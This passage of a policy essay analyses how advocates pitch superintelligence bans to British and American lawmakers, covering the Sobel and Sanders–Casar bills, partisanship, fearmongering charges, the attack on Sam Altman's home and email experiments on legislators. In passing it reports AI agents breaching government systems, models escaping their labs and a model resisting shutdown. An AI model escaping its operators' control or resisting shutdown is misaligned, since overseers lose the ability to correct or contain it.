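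Parliament had set 13 November for the bill's second reading, the stage at which MPs debate a bill's main principles. They don't appear to have debated it, which is usual for a bill introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. Six days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate due that day as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject, which could hardly be true if MPs had discussed a ban on superintelligence the previous Friday.

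Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, led the debate on 19 November. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". By then, he could point to AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States, and to a former Anthropic engineer's warning of an existential threat within the decade.

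Burnham changed his language at the end of the month. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself in ways people might be unable to understand or control. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he would put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

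- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a ban on superintelligence, though a strict reading of the first would rule out any system that people couldn't control. Burnham accepted the signatories' warning and their choice of the G20, but not their policy.

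It's unclear how much ControlAI's supporters influenced this. Burnham had just received a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, points out that a recent report by his committee had set out many of the same principles. Burnham also had a recent British example to talk about, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said attackers had carried out with the help of AI tools. That attack is an example of people misusing AI, not of AI escaping control.

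### What Sanders and Casar proposed

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act states the danger much more openly. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the bill's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the bill would outlaw any system that meets either one. The first part covers AI that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, and the second covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part is close to what Soares wanted, because anyone who reads it learns what the sponsors fear.

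The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The department would also monitor frontier AI for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

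| | Sobel's bill, in ControlAI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other advanced AI | Limits on dangerous abilities and on automated AI research | A pause, then federal charters; a ban on certain warning signs |
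| Who writes the rules | A government minister | A new federal department |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Other countries | Ministers must seek a global ban | The US must pursue international agreements |

Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the prison term in the American bill to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The British draft would punish individuals more harshly, yet it attracted Conservatives, so severe punishment by itself doesn't seem to deter politicians on the right. But those Conservatives may not have worried about penalties in a bill that was very unlikely to pass.

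Some employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and didn't want to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". These endorsements add credibility because it is hard to dismiss people who build the technology as ignorant of it.

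They do less to bring in Republicans, who controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. ABC News gave the bill "long odds" and noted that Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Both sponsors come from the left, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In November, Casar suggested that a shorter bill might "maybe even get Republican support", which implies he didn't expect much Republican support for this one.

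The sponsors also named an enemy when they first announced the bill in mid-September, promising in the opening paragraph to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans could not control. Sanders said that the future of humanity should not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar complained that advanced AI was less regulated than a food truck.

The two halves of this message can support each other. A voter who has never thought about superintelligence may already resent billionaires, and McCoy's gateway argument relies on that connection. But the listener also has to accept two claims, and a conservative who thinks AI could kill everyone but doesn't think rich people are too powerful has a reason to reject the message. The description also didn't fit the industry very well in September, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more government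 oversight than President Trump wanted.

### The objection that the ban covers today's AI

In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen argued in November that the American bill would outlaw systems people already use. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

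Schlangen quotes a press release from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, which claimed that today's models can do both. If that is true, their bill would ban those models. Schlangen adds that people could face criminal penalties for merely reckless violations.

Supporters could answer that the bill also pauses advanced AI, so it is bound to affect current systems. But the pause ends when the department is ready, while the ban on precursors has no end point, and many people who would vote to prevent a superintelligence wouldn't vote to take away software they use at work. Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes AI for what it might do rather than for harm it has done. That objection applies to every attempt to prevent extinction, because no legislature could respond after the harm had happened.

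The British draft has a similar but milder problem. Companies could keep using AI in their research as long as people approved each important stage. But a company that trained a model to break into computer systems on its own, so that it could find and fix weaknesses, could be committing an offence. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, companies are "now using AI to build their next models". A law that exempted everything current systems do would therefore allow the step that both sets of sponsors fear most, while a law with no exemptions would affect many ordinary products. A lawmaker who fully accepts the warnings about extinction can still vote against a bill because of what it exempts.

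### How an issue becomes partisan

A Republican senator who worries about superintelligence has reasons unrelated to the risk to oppose the Sanders bill. Members of Congress can't study every bill closely, so they often judge a bill by its sponsor, and Sanders is a self-described democratic socialist. By supporting the bill, the senator would also be helping Democrats with their campaign. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates, and Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

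The senator also has to consider President Trump, who had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. A Republican who defies him may face a challenger he backs in the next primary, and the industry's political funds could pay for that challenger's advertisements. Few senators would take such risks for a bill that is going to fail anyway.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines how parties in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work, and finds that they are starting to give the technology very different political meanings. It mentions an October 2025 report in which Sanders warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In June 2026 he proposed taxing the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public wealth fund. By September, anybody who followed politics already knew that Sanders saw AI as a fight between workers and billionaires. A new federal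 department gave conservatives another familiar thing to dislike, and Schlangen remarked drily that saving humanity "naturally" required a new cabinet department.

Once enough Republicans oppose the bill for these reasons, their voters start to hear that worrying about superintelligence is something Democrats do. Democrats notice that the issue annoys Republicans and talk about it more. The parties can polarise this way even if members of both began with the same fear.

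*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) supports parts of this account. Its surveys in 2022 and 2023 found that Democrats and Republicans were further apart on AI policy than on what AI would do. This suggests that the policy an advocate requests may divide the parties more than the danger the advocate describes. However, the surveys covered local officials, and few politicians had considered a ban on superintelligence at the time.

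*Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked daily public support for developing AI. From December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support was higher among Republicans than Democrats. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in government. If so, Democrats may be more willing to ban superintelligence while Trump is president, and the parties could switch positions after an election. One change of power can't establish this, and approving of AI development in general is different from having a view about extinction.

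Values seem to divide experts on AI risk less than they divide voters on taxes or abortion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the disputes came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Arguments about AI and human relationships depended more on values and on what counts as real companionship.

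This is mildly encouraging for advocates who lead with extinction, because new evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their values. But politicians, unlike podcast guests, have to win primaries, and they could turn a disagreement about forecasts into one about party loyalty, as happened with climate change in the United States.

None of this research surveyed Republican and Democratic voters about the September bill or the incidents that preceded it. It explains how a party divide could develop but doesn't measure how large the divide has become.

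### Does extinction talk belong to the left?

The best-known conservative counterexample is Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump. ABC News reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans, including Bannon, and that the issue has "scrambled political alliances". But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and attending a conference with Sanders doesn't show that he supports a new federal department.

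Several Republican senators have shown that they will regulate AI companies by sponsoring the GUARD Act with Democrats. A dislike of all technology regulation is therefore probably not the only reason Republicans oppose the Sanders bill. Because the GUARD Act doesn't address extinction, we can't infer from its sponsorship how many Republicans fear it.

Recent history also makes it hard to assign the issue to one side. In 2024, some of the politicians who dismissed existential risk most firmly were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House used that skepticism as an argument against SB 1047, and a Democratic governor vetoed the bill. In Britain, Conservative peers have been among the most outspoken about extinction. Lord Fairfax's requests to ministers in January, recorded by Parallel Parliament, were much the same as those in the Sanders bill, and his language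 was even blunter.

So conservatives don't necessarily associate extinction warnings with the left, but that may change. If only progressives introduce bans, and Democratic candidates campaign on them, Republican voters will come to make that association. American advocates who want to avoid this need a Republican to sponsor a bill soon, even a weaker one.

### The White House adopts the word

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump created another problem for American advocates by signing an executive order that directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean any AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in a November article, *What's In A Name?*, that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies.

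In court, the bill would still mean what its definition says, but most people will never read that definition. A constituent who has picked up the government's usage may think a ban on superintelligence would cover spell checkers. An aide who sees "Super Intelligence" in an official document will no longer know whether it refers to a chatbot at the tax office or a machine that could take over the world. Opponents can exploit the confusion by claiming that Sanders wants to ban what the president is trying to promote.

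Nothing suggests that the administration did this to frustrate safety advocates, but it means an adviser in Washington should probably explain the word at the start of a meeting or avoid it. Lake's "runaway machine intelligence" is clumsy, but it clearly doesn't refer to ordinary software. Casar's recent slogan, "Ban RSI", is shorter, but hardly anyone outside the field will know that RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

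### Separating the words from everything else

Sobel presented his bill as a matter of security and sovereignty, which politicians in every British party claim to care about, while Sanders combined his warning about superintelligence with a complaint about oligarchs that mostly appeals to the left. This probably lost him some conservative support, but we can't tell how much by comparing the two bills, because so much else differed between them.

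Sobel is a backbencher with a fairly low public profile, so a Conservative who supports him gives little help to a rival. Sanders has run for president twice, so even if he had delivered Sobel's speech about rogue powers and sovereignty, most Republicans would still have seen him as a rival. American leaders also had no reason to treat Sobel's British signatories as rivals, because the signatories were writing to a prime minister who controlled the parliamentary timetable and had already said no. British parties haven't had to decide how to vote on a ban, and their unity might not survive a government bill that forced them to.

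The requests differed too. Both bills would ban superintelligence, but only the American one adds a pause on all systems above a certain size, federal charters for companies and a new department. The survey of local officials and the Lords debate, in which several peers accepted the danger but rejected a moratorium, both suggest that such policy details can divide people who agree about the risk.

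A narrower bill from Casar may soon provide a more useful comparison. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", a day after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be an important priority in the new Congress. This bill would have the same sponsor and address the same danger, but ask for much less. If Republicans support it, the department and the pause were probably a major reason they stayed away before. If they don't, Casar's name or the president's opposition becomes the more likely explanation, and finding a Republican sponsor would help advocates more than rewriting the speech again.

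## Accusations of fearmongering and hidden motives

Advocates for bills like these also need lawmakers to keep trusting them, and each pitch risks that trust in a different way. Critics accuse people who lead with extinction of exaggerating the danger, sometimes for profit. People who lead with other harms can be accused of hiding their real goals. Since April 2026, extinction-first advocates have also had to answer the more serious accusation that their message encourages violence.

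### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

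Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for instance by asking for rules that a large company can afford to follow and its small rivals can't. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

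Sacks claimed that the danger is exaggerated, that Anthropic exaggerates it on purpose, and that the resulting rules favour Anthropic. The last claim is the easiest to check. California's governor had signed SB 53 two weeks before the post. The law's main duties fall on the largest developers, so Anthropic has to comply with them and most start-ups don't. He had signed SB 243, a chatbot law, the day before the post. It can burden small companies, but it came out of a campaign for child safety. Neither law looks designed to protect Anthropic from start-ups. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge, because a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still profit from a reputation for caution.

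The charge also affects non-profits. The more ControlAI's advisers rely on the AI executives who signed the extinction statement, the more natural it is to ask what those executives gain. Lazar and his co-authors, who had no start-ups to protect, were already asking this in 2023.

An adviser can answer these accusations by pointing to people who gave something up. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years there, alarmed by what he had seen. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said that most "tech geeks" don't quit because their product could end humanity, according to Common Dreams.

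A resignation like that is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed every human. His objection doesn't depend on whether the people giving the warning are sincere. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes him alongside defence officials, who had an interest of their own because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the warning seriously, citing the resignations and the models that had broken out of their labs.

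### The crying wolf argument

Suppose a minister tells colleagues in 2026 that AI may destroy humanity by 2030, and calls in favours to get a bill onto the parliamentary timetable. If the worst news about AI in 2031 is job losses, the colleagues will remember who alarmed them. The minister probably won't raise the subject again, and the next adviser who wants to talk about superintelligence will struggle to get a meeting, even if the danger is real by then.

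Putting a date on a warning makes this worse, and some recent warnings have one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic insiders warn AI could end humanity this decade, while many people find the technology "underwhelming in daily use". A lawmaker who mostly uses AI to draft letters sees little day to day to keep the warning credible.

The usual reply is that giving a probability of catastrophe is different from predicting one. One Anthropic insider quoted by Common Dreams put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. A 10% risk implies a 90% chance of no catastrophe in that time, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate.

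Simple arithmetic on a hypothetical case shows how strong this reply is. A lawmaker hears two advisers and thinks each equally likely to be right. One puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 1%, and the other puts it higher. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe.

| The second adviser's figure | Chance of a quiet decade if that figure was right | How likely the lawmaker should now think it that the second adviser was right |
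|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 48%, down from 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

The lawmaker should mostly stop listening to the adviser who said 90%, but the one who said 10% has lost almost no credibility. So the reply doesn't help advocates who speak as though disaster were nearly certain and close.

It also fails if the advocate never gave the number. A lawmaker who heard only that AI could kill everyone will remember a prediction, and an adviser who cites a 10% chance ten years later will sound like someone making excuses. Repeated warnings weaken it too. If advocates warn of twenty unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance, and none happens, they can't dismiss the whole record as luck, because the chance of all twenty failing to happen would be only about 12% if their figures were right.

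Soares's claim is different because it is conditional. He says everyone will die if companies build superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody builds it doesn't test the claim. But if a company builds something most people would call superintelligence and everybody survives, he can't defend the claim by saying the machine didn't count, unless he said beforehand what would count.

Lawmakers can also see a forecast of extinction fail, but they would not survive to see it confirmed. If a decade passes without catastrophe, they can't easily tell whether a ban worked or the danger never existed. They therefore have to judge advocates on smaller predictions, and in 2026 the people who had predicted that capable agents would escape their operators' control had a fairly good record. An adviser can protect this record by saying precisely which systems are dangerous. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,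 whom Common Dreams also quotes, called the risk from present models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A lawmaker who hears that in 2026 won't feel misled if chatbots turn out to be harmless in 2027.

### Politico and the congressional fellows

The best-documented accusation of hidden motives came in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the wider network was pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda. Bordelon wrote that this focus might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies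 with ties to the network.

Fortune (2023) took up the story four days later, writing that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence. The same week, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that most of the capital's new, well-funded AI policy groups had links to effective altruism, a movement that ranks preventing an AI catastrophe among its top priorities. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced the funding of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government. Horizon had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 it received $11.8 million from another non-profit run by Moskovitz and his wife.

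Horizon presents its work as a public service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes its aim as supplying public servants who understand technology, when lawmakers were struggling to keep up. Congress does lack that expertise, and an office that takes a free expert gets real help, but the expert's salary comes from someone with strong views about what the office should do.

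News coverage made it easy for anyone who disliked a safety proposal to ask who was paying for it, but it doesn't show how many lawmakers came to trust safety groups less. By 2024, Politico was reporting that a new wave of AI lobbyists had gained the upper hand in Washington, though the industry's money may have contributed more to that than the reporting on fellows did.

The episode applies only loosely to the harm-first pitch, because Bordelon complained that the network talked too much about apocalypse, and it was the funding that looked covert. But an advocate who mainly fears extinction and talks only about chatbots and children would be more exposed to an article like this one, because the reporter could reveal the advocate's hidden beliefs as well as the funder.

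Advocates who are frank about extinction may still face questions about money. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and some advocates now pay for videos by popular creators. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI is open about what it fears, but an MP who receives a hundred emails after such a video may want to know who paid for it.

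### When leaving something out becomes concealment

Soares argues for candour partly because he predicts that legislators will later question advocates who kept their main fear to themselves. Suppose an advocate who fears extinction tells a senator only about chatbots that harm teenagers. The senator helps to pass a law on age checks and believes the problem is solved. A year later the advocate returns to request limits on how companies train their most powerful models, and the senator asks why nobody mentioned this before.

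The advocate has no good answer, having spent a year on a law that doesn't address the main danger, and now has less credibility when asking for another. The senator may also wonder whether somebody picked the original story for effect, which would be unfair to the parents, who told it because it happened to them. The two chatbot bills don't test this prediction, because their known campaigners wanted safer chatbots and said so.

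An advocate who opens a briefing with a case about children and chatbots and reaches extinction twenty minutes later has hidden nothing, because every briefing has to start somewhere. The choice of order becomes concealment when it is meant to give the lawmaker a false idea of the advocate's aims or motives. If the lawmaker asks, "Is this what worries you most?", an advocate who has only chosen an order can say no and explain, while one who has been concealing something has to lie, dodge the question or admit it.

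Most lawmakers won't ask, though, and many meetings end early. If the advocate's website states the fear plainly, an aide can find it in two minutes, and calling the omission deceptive would be harsh. John Sherman's remark about taking side roads to the destination is a trickier case. He said it to a journalist, so he hid nothing from readers of Transformer. But a mother who joins his campaign because of what a chatbot did to her son may never see that article, and he should tell her his ultimate goal himself.

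García Martínez's advice to keep one message for all audiences removes much of this risk. A harm-first advocate can get some of the same protection by saying, "I have a bigger worry than this, which I'm happy to discuss, but the bill is worth passing anyway." Saying so may lose some of the advantage of leaving extinction out, but a lawmaker who hears about the bigger worry from the advocate has less reason to feel tricked than one who reads about it in Politico.

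### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters that morning.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that a Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the document also referred to humanity's "impending extinction". Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court.

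Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported that his public defender blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". By July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the defence was saying he had been in acute psychosis, and a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It isn't certain that the attacker acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

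His link to the campaign group PauseAI is better established because PauseAI described it. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It says he joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role and attended no events. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and went silent after being told firmly that it would.

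### Do extinction warnings encourage violence?

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Fortune that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, never advocates violence. But Weiss-Blatt argued that apocalyptic talk can still radicalise young, anxious people.

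The worry has some basis, because anyone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on its chief executive as self-defence. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the safety community. But Covarrubias also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

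Robert Wright (2026) argues in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that speakers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither advocated nor meant to encourage, though some speech may still make it more likely. He applies the same standard to the industry. OpenAI's president gave $50 million to a political fund that fights AI regulation, and Wright sees no reason to consider Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments a bigger cause of violence than the belief that rich people are keeping those arguments from getting a fair hearing. Altman and other executives have also spoken publicly about AI causing mass destruction, so a rule against frightening forecasts would apply to them too.

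One case can't show how much extinction warnings add to the risk of violence. Many people have heard them, and hardly any have attacked anyone. If the defence is right about psychosis, the man might have fixated on a different enemy had he never heard of superintelligence.

Leading with concrete harms wouldn't avoid the problem either. Data centres are one of the everyday subjects Sherman wants advocates to raise. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers", though police gave no motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

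PauseAI argues that organised groups make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no peaceful way to act may end up acting alone. Stop AI's history complicates this, because a group that enforces its rules by expelling people can't stop them from starting another group. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protests. One of them, Sam Kirchner, later allegedly assaulted a Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

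Whatever caused the attack, it made lobbying harder. Elmore flew to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the firebomb when she landed. Soares warned that killing for a cause makes leaders who support the cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists, according to a round-up in The AI Daily Brief. A senator close to backing a bill on superintelligence would have had a reason to wait.

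The Center for AI Safety had already faced a smaller version of this problem with Sherman. It hired him to turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation" (*John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*), and they had parted by mid-November 2025, though it is less clear why. On an online forum, the user dirk wrote that the Center had fired Sherman for saying that the public would try to destroy AI labs if it understood the danger. Another commenter paraphrased him as saying that people should burn the labs down, and someone replied that he had not called for violence at all. These paraphrases alone don't establish that Sherman went beyond predicting what the public would do and came close to recommending it.

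dirk thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and cared more about status than truth. Someone else in the thread saw a practical reason for the decision: a remark like that can make the job much harder for colleagues who need allies to pass a law. Those colleagues were already asking legislators to believe that AI could kill everyone, and an opponent with a clip of Sherman talking about wrecked laboratories could have visited the same offices the next day.

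## An experiment with emails to 7,300 state legislative offices

In late 2021 two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, sent American state legislators different emails about AI policy, assigned at random. The experiment held constant much of what varies between lobbying campaigns. Nobody seems to have run another experiment on lawmakers with messages about AI since then. None of the emails was about extinction, so the results can't show whether extinction warnings or concrete harms work better as a pitch, but they are useful for designing a direct test.

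### Six versions of an email

The Schiffs worked with what they call a leading non-partisan AI think tank. They wrote six emails and sent them at random to the offices of nearly every state legislator in the country, about 7,300 in all. The emails also invited recipients to a webinar for state legislators that December.

Two of the emails in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) told a story, two offered expert information, and two served as controls, giving only some background on the think tank. In each pair, one email presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition and the other as an ethical matter. A competitive story might describe the growing rivalry between the United States and China. An ethical one might describe Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. To measure engagement,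 the Schiffs tracked who clicked through to the story or fact sheet, who clicked to register for the webinar, and who attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many responded to the control email. Another email trial from the same year provides a plausible rate. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) reached 6,509 state legislators with an email about child maltreatment, and 3.2% clicked the link to a policy brief. If the Schiffs' control email had done equally well, expert information would have raised the rate to 4.1% and a story to 4.3%, a gain of about one percentage point each. With a third of the offices in each group, roughly 78 would have responded to the control, 100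 to expert information and 104 to a story. The Schiffs also counted webinar registrations, so their real numbers may have been higher. Either way, they were right to conclude only that stories did as well as expertise.

The ethical emails engaged as many legislators as the competitive ones, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. These two results are weaker evidence than the others because the researchers could randomise the emails but not the states. They also saw a dilemma for anyone trying to inform lawmakers, since the legislatures that most need information probably have the least capacity to read it.

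Advocates can use either a story or expert information to warn about extinction or concrete harms. ControlAI's advisers use expert information when they hand over the list of scientists who signed the extinction statement, and they use a story when they describe a model that tried to avoid being shut down. A harm-first advocate can bring a grieving parent or a paediatrician. The experiment suggests that both forms get attention, but it provides much less evidence about which danger to name. The ethical emails come fairly close to a harm-first pitch, but advocates would not use the competitive ones to argue for a ban on superintelligence, because rivalry with China is one of the usual arguments against such a ban.

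### From a click to a vote

Clicks on a link can be a poor measure of support, because a legislator might click out of sympathy, curiosity or irritation, and the person clicking may be an aide. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes an experiment in which 20 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories received an email asking them to sign a public pledge. Of these, 35% clicked the link to the pledge, but none signed it.

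Purtle and colleagues saw a similar drop at an earlier stage. When the subject line mentioned economic impact, 22.8% of legislators opened the email, compared with 18.5% in the control group. The whole gain came from Democrats. But the economic emails got no more clicks than the others, so open rates alone would have been a misleading measure of success. Of all the legislators who received the first email, only 16 asked to consult the researchers.

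A message that gets legislators' attention can still lose their support. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that stories could reduce their support. Purtle and colleagues describe apparently the same experiment, in which fictional stories about affected people made Democrats more supportive and Republicans less so. A story about a child and a chatbot might do better with Republicans, given how many Republican senators sponsored the GUARD Act. But even if legislators from both parties clicked on it at the same rate, they might not vote the same way.

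The Schiffs also sent their emails about a year before the release of ChatGPT. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, a 440% increase over 2022. The emails may have interested readers partly because AI policy was new to them, and it is much less new now.

### What officials said about AI's risks

In December 2021 the Schiffs invited the same legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, about 2% of those invited. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff published in January 2026, reports the results. About two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address.

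The parties disagreed more about particular uses of AI. Half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, and the gap over autonomous weapons was just as wide. On personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the two parties were only five points apart. A harm-first pitch that opens with a wrongful arrest may therefore divide a committee that would have agreed about what an algorithm recommends to teenagers. On remedies, two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, while most Republicans preferred something looser.

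The paper pairs the survey with case studies, including one from Idaho that shows how changing a bill's framing can also change its content. In 2019 a Republican representative, Greg Chaney, sponsored a bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. After opponents denied this, Chaney began to stress that nobody could see inside the "black box". The legislature then passed the bill unanimously, but only after removing the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The focus on transparency and the removal of this requirement probably both helped the bill pass. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts relied on the software, also supported the bill.

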